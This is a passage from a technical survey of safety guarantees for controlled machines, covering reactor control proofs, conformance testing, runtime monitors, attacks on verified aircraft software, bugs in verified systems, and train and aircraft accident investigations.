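*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) applies this formula to a constant-temperature reactor with four substances, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. With the paper's constants, L = 1.11 and w = 0.0035 mol/L, the radius after nine steps is 0.05 mol/L. Planned concentrations must stay at least that far from both limits, which rules out a quarter of the allowed range.

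Many tube methods add a second controller that pulls the plant back towards the planned path. If this controller shrank each deviation to 80 per cent of its size at every step, the tube's radius would never exceed 5w, or 0.0175 mol/L. This shrinkage is difficult to prove for a nonlinear reactor, and some studies skip the proof. *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) applies tube control to a stirred tank but leaves out the tightened limits, and acknowledges that the constraints are then no longer guaranteed to hold.

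### What the margin costs

Bo and colleagues calculate that the most productive steady state within their limits is at 354.98 K, just below the 355 K boundary. By the same equations, running 2 degrees below that boundary would cut output by about 6 per cent.

Heinlein and colleagues measured how much performance is lost to a guarantee on a simulated chain of up to five tanks, with reaction rates and heats of reaction uncertain by 30 per cent either way. Ordinary predictive control broke the temperature limit. Their first robust controller plans one sequence of inputs that must work in every case. The second divides the box of states the plant could reach into regions and plans different inputs for each, since the controller will later know which region the plant is in. The table shows how much higher each robust controller's cost was than that of a controller that knew the constants exactly.

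| Tanks | Single plan: extra cost | Divided plan: extra cost | Single plan: time per decision (s) | Divided plan: time per decision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 29% | 1.7 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 61% | 14% | 16.4 | 111.5 |
| 5 | 42% | 22% | 42.8 | 72.4 |

The 22 per cent is measured on a score that penalises missed production targets and abrupt changes of input, so it does not mean 22 per cent less profit. Planning for feedback removed roughly half or more of the penalty in most cases, without changing the physical assumptions. Decisions are an hour apart, which leaves enough time for the computation, but the theorem covers the state only at each step, not the temperature in between.

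A bound can apply to performance instead of safety. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) computes the exact worst-case loss for a stirred tank that starts near its target. The controller plans one to five steps ahead, and its solver may stop before it finds the best plan.

An industrial example shows how far practice can fall short of the theory. The chemical company BASF supplied a model of a reactor that turns monomer, the raw material, into 20,680 kg of polymer per batch. do-mpc's *Industrial polymerization reactor*, a worked example from a control software package, gives the equations. The contents must stay within 2 degrees of 90 °C for quality. For safety, they must also never hold enough monomer to exceed 109 °C if all cooling failed. That temperature is

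T_ad = T + (H/c_p)(m_A/m)

where m_A/m is the monomer's share of the total mass, and H and c_p are now per kilogram. With H at its estimated 950 kJ/kg, a reactor at 90 °C may contain 10 per cent monomer. If H could be 30 per cent higher, the safe share is 7.7 per cent, and the operator has to feed the reactor more cautiously.

Subramanian, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 batches with this uncertainty in *On the Practical Design of Tube-enhanced Multi-stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. A tube controller averaged 3.1 hours per batch and broke the 109 °C limit in 14 batches. A design that planned explicitly for nine combinations of reaction rate and heat, and used a tube-like correction for smaller disturbances, averaged 1.96 hours with no violations. Its margins, 1 degree for the cooling-failure limit and 0.3 for the quality limit, came from simulated worst cases, not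 from a proof. Subramanian and colleagues say that guarantees exist in theory, but that the assumptions behind them are very difficult to verify in practice.

### Machine-checked proofs for a batch reactor

*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) uses the theorem prover from the train studies to prove that a controller keeps a batch reactor below its maximum temperature. Two substances combine in the closed, insulated reactor and release heat. At each decision, the controller calculates the highest temperature the reaction could reach before the next one, and switches the reaction off if that temperature is too high. The proofs hold for any values of the constants, and the most advanced proof lets the reaction rate vary with temperature and both concentrations.

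Two simplifications remove much of the danger from Bohrer's model. KeYmaera X handles polynomial equations, so Bohrer replaces the Arrhenius exponential with a straight line. In the stirred tank above, a line fitted at 350 K gives a 71 per cent rise in the reaction rate by 360 K, but the actual rate doubles. A line chosen to lie above the curve would be safe but would give a looser bound. The model also assumes that the reaction stops as soon as the controller switches it off, whereas BASF's cooling-failure limit exists because a real reaction continues until the monomer runs out.

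The bound is also loose. In the models with a temperature-dependent rate, Bohrer bounds the temperature after time t by multiplying the starting value by 1 + 2at, where a is the rate of exponential growth. The interval between decisions is set to 1/(2a), so the predicted temperature is always double the current one, and the controller shuts the reaction off at half the permitted maximum. On an absolute scale, a reactor with a 355 K limit could run only below 177.5 K. A shorter interval would give a usable rule.

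### Shutdown systems, relief valves and their logic

Most plants rely on separate layers of equipment for protection. The ordinary control system runs the process. If the temperature or pressure crosses a threshold, an independent shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves stops the feed or applies emergency cooling. If that fails too, a relief valve vents the vessel before it bursts.

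The international standard IEC 61511 grades shutdown functions by how often they may fail when needed. Level 1 allows a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, level 2 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and level 3 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Engineers estimate this probability from failure records. If a valve sticks unnoticed at a rate of λ per year and technicians test it every τ years, it is stuck about λτ/2 of the time on average. With λ = 0.02, the valve fails about 1 per cent of the time when needed if it is tested every year, and about 3 per cent if it is tested every three years.

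Suppose a reactor would overheat once in 10 years without protection, and the shutdown system and the relief valve each fail 1 per cent of the time when needed. If their failures are independent, both will fail when needed once in 100,000 years. If a tenth of the shutdown failures have a cause that also disables the relief valve, such as polymer clogging both, this will happen about once in 10,000 years, so assuming independence would understate the risk about tenfold.

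The shutdown logic is the part that engineers can prove correct. A typical rule closes the feed valve if at least two of three sensors read too high, and keeps it closed until an operator presses reset. Three sensors, a reset button and one bit of memory have only 32 combinations, so a program called a model checker can examine them all. It would find, for instance, a fault that lets reset reopen the valve while the reactor is still too hot. Real programs have timers and many more signals, but the method is the same. The proof gives an output guarantee, which covers the controller's command to close the valve. The likelihood that the valve then moves has to be estimated from failure statistics.

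Engineers need the reactor model to check whether a shutdown acts soon enough. In the stirred tank, at 355 K with 0.5 mol/L of reactant and the coolant at 300 K, the temperature is already rising at 29 K per minute. A shutdown that took 10 seconds to act would let it rise by about another 8 K. A relief valve likewise requires a calculation, based on laboratory measurements, of how fast the runaway reaction produces vapour. Thresholds on temperature alone can also give no warning while unreacted material builds up in a cool reactor.

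### Learned controllers

Bo and colleagues trained 20 neural-network controllers on the simulated stirred tank by reinforcement learning, which rewards a controller for good results over many trials. Although the training rewarded them for staying in the safe set, the controllers left it in 8.42 per cent of test runs on average, with individual rates from 0.02 to 13.90 per cent. Bo and colleagues then added a supervisor, a program that uses the reactor model to check each proposed action and retrains the controller if the action is unsafe. One controller then completed 10,000 runs without leaving the set.

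The supervisor also had to allow for disturbances. When it checked only the model's expected next state, a controller trained for the disturbed reactor left the safe set in 28 of 10,000 runs. There were no failures when it searched for the worst disturbance before accepting each action. The safety theorem allows unlimited retraining within one step, but the 6 seconds between decisions leave time for about two rounds.

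Alsmeier and colleagues removed the need for a supervisor by proving that a neural network stays close to a robust controller. If neither controller's output can change too steeply, and the network is accurate at closely spaced training points, then its error between those points is also bounded. Their four-substance reactor needed 6.4 million points, and the number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The network was about 35 times faster than the original controller. Its certified error bound was 0.05 mol/L, 36 times the largest error at any training point, and allowing for that error accounts for about 70 per cent of the tube's width. They estimated the original controller's steepness from only 10,000 sampled points, so the bound would be invalid if the controller were steeper somewhere between them.

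Both studies used simulations. The electronics company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR reported in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column in a real plant for 35 days, but that record does not establish a worst-case bound. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that explicit guarantees for safety-critical plants still need significant research. A more cautious approach, used in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025), lets the learning adjust only the numbers in the hand-written recipes and simple linear controllers that many plants run on, so engineers can still read the result.

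### Ageing equipment, living cells and the comparison with trains

Deposits on a reactor's walls gradually weaken its cooling. In the stirred tank, the coldest coolant can hold the most productive state, near 355 K, only until UA has fallen by about a fifth. A certificate computed for clean walls then no longer applies. Engineers can assume dirty walls from the start and lose output, or measure the cooling regularly and recompute the bound. The product can also weaken cooling. In BASF's model, heat transfer falls by nearly half during a batch as polymer replaces water, but this change is predictable and the equations already include it.

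Biological processes have much wider parameter ranges. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* (2025) computes reachable sets over a very short time span for an enzyme reaction whose rate constants are known only to within a factor of ten. If the stirred tank's reaction could be ten times faster than measured, the highest safe concentration at 355 K would fall from 0.51 to 0.05 mol/L, which would rule out normal operation. Living cells also adapt and mutate, so a range measured in one batch may not cover the next.

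The stirred-tank equations also assume perfect mixing, but a large vessel can have hot spots that its sensors miss. *Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction–Diffusion Systems* (2026) provides sound bounds for a reaction that varies from place to place, but leaves coupled equations to future work. Modeling runaway requires at least two coupled equations, one for concentration and one for temperature.

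Safety guarantees for chemical control are therefore less well supported than those for train control. The full freight-train proof covers the forces that make stopping harder, and its bound was still fairly tight in simulation. The machine-checked reactor proofs leave out the exponential rise in reaction rate and the heat released after shutdown, both of which make runaway worse. Robust predictive control includes the exponential rise, and its guarantees are useful where engineers know the constants to within a stated range and keep checking them. For a vessel whose chemistry or cooling may drift outside that range, the independent shutdown system and the relief valve remain the main protection.

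## Experiments that compare the model with the machine

A safety proof covers a model of a machine, so it can't reveal changes in the real machine, such as fouling on a reactor's walls or weakening in a train's brakes. Engineers therefore compare the model with recordings of the machine before they rely on the proof, and keep comparing them while the machine runs. Software researchers have also attacked and tested finished systems that came with proofs, then traced the faults they found to their sources.

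### Fitting the disturbance set to recordings

In conformance testing, engineers run the machine many times and log its starting state, inputs and measured outputs. For each run, they compute the model's reachable set from the same starting state and inputs. If any measurement lies outside its reachable set, they enlarge the model's disturbance set until the reachable sets contain every measurement.

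Suppose a vehicle in a model brakes at exactly 1.0 m/s², so its speed falls from 30 to 29 m/s in one second. In three recorded stops, the speed after one second is 28.97, 29.05 and 29.12 m/s. The model without disturbances fails all three tests. It passes them all if it allows a disturbance of up to 0.12 m/s² in either direction, which is the smallest symmetric range that covers all three stops.

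Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, turned this into the optimisation problem of making the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every measurement inside them. In a linear model, disturbances spread the output by the same amount around every predicted path, so they only had to subtract the prediction from each measurement and fit one family of sets around the differences. The computation took only seconds.

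They recorded a six-joint robot arm for 33 minutes and 20 seconds, taking a measurement every 4 milliseconds. They treated nearly every measurement as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 test cases per joint. The simplest model included only the joint's motion. Others added the delay between computer and motors, the observer (the software that estimates joint speed from position), or both. The table gives results for the first joint, which its motor can accelerate at about 20 rad/s² in either direction.

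| Model (discrete-time) | Added acceleration disturbance (± rad/s²) | Size of reachable sets, relative to simplest model |
|---|---|---|
| Motion only | 2.20 | 100% |
| Motion and observer | 1.73 | 10% |
| Motion and delay | 1.78 | 8% |
| Motion, observer and delay | 0.76 | 7% |

All four models pass the test because they contain every measurement. The simplest passes only because its disturbance set covers effects that the fullest model describes explicitly. Modelling these effects tightened the bound about fifteenfold without excluding any recorded behaviour.

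The simple models had passed, but they were still not safe to design with. Liu and colleagues next used a computer to choose new controller settings that minimised the bound on the arm's tracking error. For the first joint, a motion-only model gave a bound less than half the size of the fullest model's. But the settings computed from the models without delay were too aggressive and made the real robot unstable. The original recordings, made with gentler settings, had not shown the effect of the delay. With the fullest model, all measurements from a further run on the robot stayed inside the predicted sets.

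### One hard impact

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) describes a bound that failed when one condition changed. Tang and Althoff fitted a model to ten runs of a robot repeatedly striking a wooden board, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The model's bounds contained every measurement from further runs at three speeds in between. They failed at 0.25 m/s because the harder impact tilted the robot's mounting, and the model did not include that tilt.

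Adding one run at 0.25 m/s to the data was enough to make the model contain the other recordings at that speed, but the allowed error in contact force grew from 153.5 to 239.6 newtons in either direction. That is a large share of the study's example safety limit of 300 newtons. The model uses the same error range at every speed, so one hard impact also loosened the bound for gentle ones. The engineers could instead exclude speeds above 0.2 m/s from the operating domain and keep the tighter bound, provided something prevents the robot from moving faster.

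### Disturbances that no test has produced

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that conformance can be checked for the recorded samples but not proved in general. Many different machines could have produced the same recordings, and some of them could behave differently in the next run.

If n independent runs produce no violation, and future runs come from the same conditions as the tests, then with 95 per cent confidence the probability of a violation per run is below about 3/n. Sixty runs without a violation therefore support a limit of 5 per cent. Showing that a train meets the US regulator's target for overshoot, 5 in a million, would take about 600,000 stops without an overshoot. This calculation does not apply to the robot arm's 497,880 test cases, because they overlap and all come from about half an hour of motion.

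*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) derives bounds of this kind without assuming any particular distribution of disturbances. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) took the largest disturbances seen in about 100 trials of model ships as the limits. In 60 later trials with waves, the disturbance exceeded those limits twice. That need not have carried a ship outside its reachable set, but it shows that disturbances could be larger than any seen in the first trials.

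*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports a test on a one-tenth-scale car in which limits from a single run were too optimistic. Limits from three pooled runs covered 98.2 per cent of a separate run, which met a 95 per cent target but not a 99 per cent one. These percentages do not apply to surfaces or weather that the tests left out.

The kind of match also determines which proofs carry over to the machine. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give the example of a model in which a pendulum's angle is either +a at both of two moments or −a at both. A real pendulum that went from +a to −a would pass the test above, since each measurement separately lies in the reachable set. A proof that the angle stays between −a and +a would still hold for the machine, but a proof that it never changes sign would not. A proof about sequences needs trace conformance, a stricter test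 in which the model must be able to reproduce the entire recording.

Large systems also have many combinations of parts to test. If a car's brake system has five parts, each available in three versions, there are 243 complete systems to test. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove that if each part's model contains that part's behaviour, the models can be connected into one that contains the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers then need to analyse only the 15 part versions, each separately. They demonstrated the method on a brake test bench, where they also updated the disturbance sets after late design changes instead of rebuilding the models.

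### Turning the proof into a monitor

A runtime monitor continues the comparison after testing ends. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer developed, derives such a monitor from a proved model. The monitor is a formula that relates the machine's values before a step to its values after it. If the formula is true, some run of the model leads from the first set of values to the second. The safety proof covers every run of the model, so a machine whose steps all pass has stayed within what the proof covers. ModelPlex does most of the reasoning in advance, so only arithmetic remains during operation.

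One part of the monitor checks decisions before they reach the motors or brakes. For the simple train controller described earlier, it would accept full braking at any time, and any other permitted acceleration only if the remaining distance exceeds S. The formula does not depend on how the controller reached its decision, and the monitor replaces each unacceptable command with a fallback, so the controller can be an unverified neural network. A bad network makes the train brake too often, but it cannot command the train out of the proved envelope.

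A second part checks the physical motion. If the model allows braking rates from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s², a vehicle braking from 30 m/s should be moving at 28.9 to 29.1 m/s one second later. A speed of 29.5 m/s would mean that the brakes are weaker than assumed in the proof. Platzer compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older design that also uses monitors to protect a system from its main controller. ModelPlex monitors are proved correct, and they check the whole model, including the physics.

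### Detection, fallback and sensors

The part of the monitor that checks decisions can discard a wrong one before it has any physical effect, but the part that checks motion can detect a mismatch with the model only after the motion has happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* proves that violations are detected at the earliest possible moment, but it guarantees recovery only in the model, and only if the fallback could have intervened when the violation began.

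Sensor error delays detection further. Suppose the speed sensor in the braking example can be wrong by 0.2 m/s in either direction, and wet ground has lowered braking to 0.5 m/s². After one second, the vehicle is only 0.4 m/s faster than the model allows, and errors in the two readings could account for that. The monitor is certain to detect the mismatch only after 2 seconds, when the vehicle has travelled 59 m. A wider disturbance set would prevent false alarms but delay detection more.

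The fallback must also still work when the monitor triggers it. To ensure this, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) computes a normal plan and a fallback plan at every step, with the fallback leading to a recovery region. Both plans begin with the same action, so if the monitor detects a fault after that action, the system can still complete the fallback. The guarantee fails if the monitor misses a perception fault or the recovery region is wrong. Near the limit of a car's grip, modest changes in grip can change the states from which the car can recover, according to *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026). Aircraft, like reactors, have no fallback as simple as a train's full braking.

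Finally, the monitor needs reliable readings. If a train moves at 30 m/s but its sensor reads 27, the formula for S gives 397 m when the train needs 486. The monitor would then approve an acceleration that makes a safe stop impossible. An independent position sensor would expose the error by showing that the train covers 30 m in a second instead of 27. If the train calculates its position from the same faulty speed reading, the two values agree and the monitor can't detect the error.

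### Attacks on aircraft with verified software

A hostile tester looks for what the designers failed to consider. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used such testers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which aimed to build vehicles whose software remote attackers could not exploit. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports the results for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

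Before the work began, professional attackers took control of the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then rewrote much of its software, about 80,000 lines. They proved that the new version had no memory errors, rejected all malformed messages and those without valid credentials, and eventually acted on every valid message it received. The attackers had six weeks and full access to the source code, but could not break in remotely.

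In the second phase, both aircraft ran seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The kernel separated the critical software from an ordinary Linux system that handled a camera. This time the attackers had full control of the Linux system from the start. They destroyed the camera application during a quadcopter flight but could not affect the flight. The researchers therefore needed to verify only the parts that kept the rest of the software contained.

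The third phase added a geofence, a verified monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. In demonstrations, neither malicious software loaded by a maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

The rules limited what these results can support. DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks requiring physical access to the quadcopter. Radio jamming could still block messages, since the proof covered only those that arrived. The early proofs concerned software security and did not bound the aircraft's motion in wind or after a motor failure. A failed six-week attack is a finite test, though a demanding one, because the testers knew the design and were looking for its weakest point.

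Such proofs are expensive. Designing and writing seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years, and proving them correct took another 11.

### Bugs in verified software

Other researchers have looked for bugs in verified programs and recorded where they were. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, and each came with machine-checked proofs that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. More than eight months of code review and testing produced 16 bugs:

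| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code: messages | 5 | The server assumed that one read would return a client's whole request |
| Connecting code: disk | 3 | The server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Connecting code: resource limits | 3 | A server that had fallen far behind could crash the others when it tried to catch up |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make the checker accept an incorrect program |
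| Specification | 2 | The proof still passed after the researchers disabled protection against duplicate requests |

The shim layer, as Fonseca and colleagues call it, is the code that connects verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. A server that has crashed or hung returns no wrong answers, so proofs about correct answers did not rule out these failures.

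The researchers searched specifically for bugs in the consistency protocols themselves and found none, but they found many known protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code. The evidence therefore favours verification for the parts it covers, and suggests testing where those parts meet the rest of the system. The team built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three prototypes, so the exact proportions mean little, and the researchers did not search the underlying operating systems or hardware.

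CompCert, a verified compiler built for practical use, translates C programs into machine instructions and shows a similar pattern. Fisher and colleagues describe a 2011 project that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that its developers had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, though every other compiler tested had bugs in the same stages.

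*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviewed the bugs found in CompCert's releases and again traced them to the parts that users have to trust without proof. Most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the final instructions. When a proof covers only a design, errors can also enter in the code that implements it. Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, has a formal specification, but *finding bugs in raft implementations*, a post by Antithesis, which sells software testing, describes faults in programs that implement it.

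The 2022 review recommends checking CompCert's description of machine instructions against the behaviour of real processors. This is conformance testing, the same method used for the robot arm.

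## Operating records and accident investigations

Railways, airlines and air forces have run automatic safety systems for decades, far longer than any test programme. Their operating records cover the whole system, so they rarely show how much of a good result came from proofs, from testing, or from staff and surroundings. Accident investigators study a single failure, but in enough detail to identify which assumption was false.

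### Paris Metro Line 14

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998 with driverless trains. RATP, the city's transport operator, had required the supplier to write the train protection software with the B method. In this method, programmers start with a mathematical specification, refine it into code in steps, and prove that each step preserves the required properties.

RATP chose proof because of its experience with SACEM, an earlier system for a busy suburban line. In *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2017) recounts that on-site tests revealed unsafe behaviour in SACEM, and that experts then used formal proof to find and fix bugs the tests had missed. Bonvoisin counts about 20 unsafe scenarios that they corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989, and reports no unsafe behaviour in the next 26 years. CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, claims more than 25 years of reliable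 service for Line 14 itself in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024).

All of Line 14's safety-critical software, about 150,000 lines of code by Bonvoisin's count, came from B. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, gives 86,000 lines and 27,800 statements to prove. The tool proved all but 8.1 per cent of these automatically. The remaining statements, about 2,250, needed human guidance, which took about seven person-months.

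The proofs cover only the software's discrete logic, such as which train may enter a section of track, not braking. The processors attach check codes to their data to detect calculation errors, which protects against hardware faults that the proofs don't cover. RATP also tested the system extensively. Line 14's trains run underground on rubber tyres, so they never have to brake on wet leaves, and doors along the platform edge make it hard for passengers to reach the track. Any of these could account for part of the good record.

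A clean record also supports only a modest bound. By the 3/n rule used for tests, 26 years without an unsafe event give 95 per cent confidence that such events occur less often than about once in nine years. The 20 scenarios are better evidence of the value of proof than the record, because experts found them in software that engineers had already tested.

### Positive Train Control in the United States

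Positive Train Control (PTC) brakes a train automatically if its crew is about to pass a stop signal, exceed a speed limit, enter a work zone without permission or cross a wrongly set switch. Congress required it on many main lines in 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. By the end of 2020, it was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles the law covers.

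The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had by then identified more than 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, in which about 300 people died. These figures measure the need for PTC rather than its success. A fall in such accidents after 2020 would be evidence of success, but railways have also changed their traffic, crew rules and equipment, so we could not attribute the whole fall to PTC.

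The braking programs in service rely on the agreed method of analysis described earlier, not on a machine-checked proof. A record without collisions can't show that the programs brake no earlier than necessary, because a program that always brakes far too early would produce the same record. PTC's operating domain also has gaps, since PTC does not protect road vehicles at level crossings or prevent every low-speed collision.

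### Collision avoidance on airliners

In 1986, an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. In 1989, the FAA issued a rule requiring large airliners to carry the collision avoidance system TCAS, and the rule took full effect in 1993. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), between 1967 and 1987 the board issued 116 recommendations on mid-air collisions, 11 of which called for this kind of equipment.

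No mid-air collision on the scale of Cerritos followed in the United States, and airlines worldwide now make more than 30 million flights a year. Major collisions elsewhere include those over Überlingen in 2002 and Brazil in 2006. In Brazil, an airliner collided with a business jet whose transponder was not transmitting, and 154 people died. TCAS finds other aircraft by querying their transponders, so neither crew received a warning.

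In the 1990s, researchers wrote much of TCAS's logic in a formal language and checked it by machine for gaps and contradictions. These checks did not prove that TCAS would keep two aircraft apart. Engineers estimated how well it would do so from simulated encounters and monitoring in service. The safe regions described earlier are for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. In FAA studies, the airliner version of ACAS X improved safety by 20 per cent and issued 65 per cent fewer alerts. These figures compare the two systems and do not establish a worst-case bound.

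TCAS is also the last of several protections. Controllers, flight rules and pilots watching for other aircraft resolve most conflicts before it acts. A fall in the number of collisions may therefore be due as much to better radar as to TCAS.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness in a tight turn and fly into the ground. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. A computer repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If it will soon be too late for a pull-up to avoid the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and climbs.

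By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are easier to attribute than an absence of train collisions, because flight data can show an aircraft diving towards the ground, the pilot not reacting and the computer commanding a recovery. They are evidence that the system works, but they don't validate a proof, because the developers relied mainly on simulation and flight tests. The number of saves is also little guide to the worst case. The system's prediction still depends on an accurate map, correct position data and an aircraft that responds normally.

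The system had to wait until close to the last safe moment to intervene. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so intervening much earlier would interfere with ordinary missions. Pilots might then switch the system off and lose its protection.

### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 ft near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller handling two workstations alone noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's TCAS units, which coordinate by radio, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

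In its 2004 final report, Germany's accident investigation bureau cited the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also found that the international rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air traffic control company had tolerated having only one controller on duty at night.

The coordinated TCAS instructions were safe only if both crews followed them. The controller's instruction would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level. The two safety procedures failed in combination because TCAS did not take the controller's instruction into account and the controller did not know what TCAS had advised.

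No formal guarantee covered this case. The later proofs for ACAS X would not have covered it either, because they assume that the pilot follows the advisory and that the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system.

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it. An NTSB board presentation (2026) cites the same rule in current FAA guidance. The designers of TCAS also improved its logic for reversing an instruction during an encounter, so it can respond better when one aircraft moves the wrong way. The rule makes the original assumption that crews obey TCAS more likely to hold, and the new logic enlarges the disturbance set to include some crews that disobey.

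### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a CRJ700 regional jet collided about 278 ft above sea level over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The jet carried TCAS, which issues traffic advisories to alert the crew to nearby aircraft and resolution advisories to tell them to climb or descend. TCAS suppresses all resolution advisories below 900 ft above the ground when the aircraft is descending, and below 1,100 ft when it is climbing. The jet's crew therefore received only a traffic advisory, about 20 seconds before the collision, and FAA guidance prohibits pilots from manoeuvring on that alone. The NTSB found that the jet's pilots did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact.

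The threshold dates from a time when TCAS could not detect whether another aircraft was on the ground, so aircraft waiting to take off set off resolution advisories in those coming in to land. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the threshold.

Replacing the jet's TCAS with the newer ACAS X would not have been enough, because the airliner version of ACAS X has the same thresholds. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, reported by Wagner (2026) in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the jet's crew would have received the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier with ACAS X. When the investigators also lowered the threshold for resolution advisories to 300 ft, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 per cent. A helicopter version of ACAS X, still in development, cut the risk by more than half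 without changing the jet's TCAS.

No formal guarantee covered this encounter. The proofs about ACAS X concern the advisories it issues, and it would not have issued a resolution advisory at this height. The proofs also assume that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, but the jet was circling to reach a different runway.

At low altitude, safety depended on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified it. Both crews were looking at small lights against a lit city. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind".

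The helicopter was above the 200 ft ceiling of its route. *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026) reports that its crew probably saw an altitude reading about 100 ft below the true one. An Army flight check allowed these altimeters an error of up to 70 ft, which matters little in cruising flight but is about a third of the route's ceiling. Most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed believed that staying below the ceiling kept them clear of landing aircraft, but the FAA had not designed the route to guarantee that.

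The assumption that pilots would see and avoid each other at night on crossing paths failed. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. In March 2025, the FAA removed that part of the route and barred the use of certain runways during the limited helicopter operations it still allowed. The NTSB made 50 further recommendations in its final report. Wagner's presentation includes proposals to lower the ACAS X thresholds, which would extend the system's operating domain to heights like this one.

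### Talerddig, October 2024

On the evening of 21 October 2024, two passenger trains collided head-on near Talerddig, on a single-track line in Wales. One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries. The westbound train should have waited in a passing loop, but it slid 1,080 m beyond its stopping point. Since 2011, the line has used the European Train Control System, whose specification Platzer and Quesel studied. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its findings in *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026).

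The onboard equipment triggered full braking at 91 km/h, about 640 m before the train's stopping point. Stopping in that distance requires an average deceleration of 0.50 m/s². The brakes deliver about 0.88 m/s² on good rails, but the train averaged about 0.32 m/s² and passed its stopping point at 54 km/h. A shower had dampened the rails, which also carried traces of leaf material. RAIB estimated a friction coefficient of 0.06, which is low but not exceptional for the area in October.

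The equipment also applied the emergency brake, but on these trains it is no stronger than full service braking. More force would not have helped, because the wheels were already sliding. Beyond the loop, friction fell to about 0.035 and the line descended at 1 in 56. On that slope, gravity accelerates a train at about 0.18 m/s², and the remaining grip could only cancel this. The train ran downhill at a nearly constant speed with its brakes fully applied, so the fallback action no longer led to safety.

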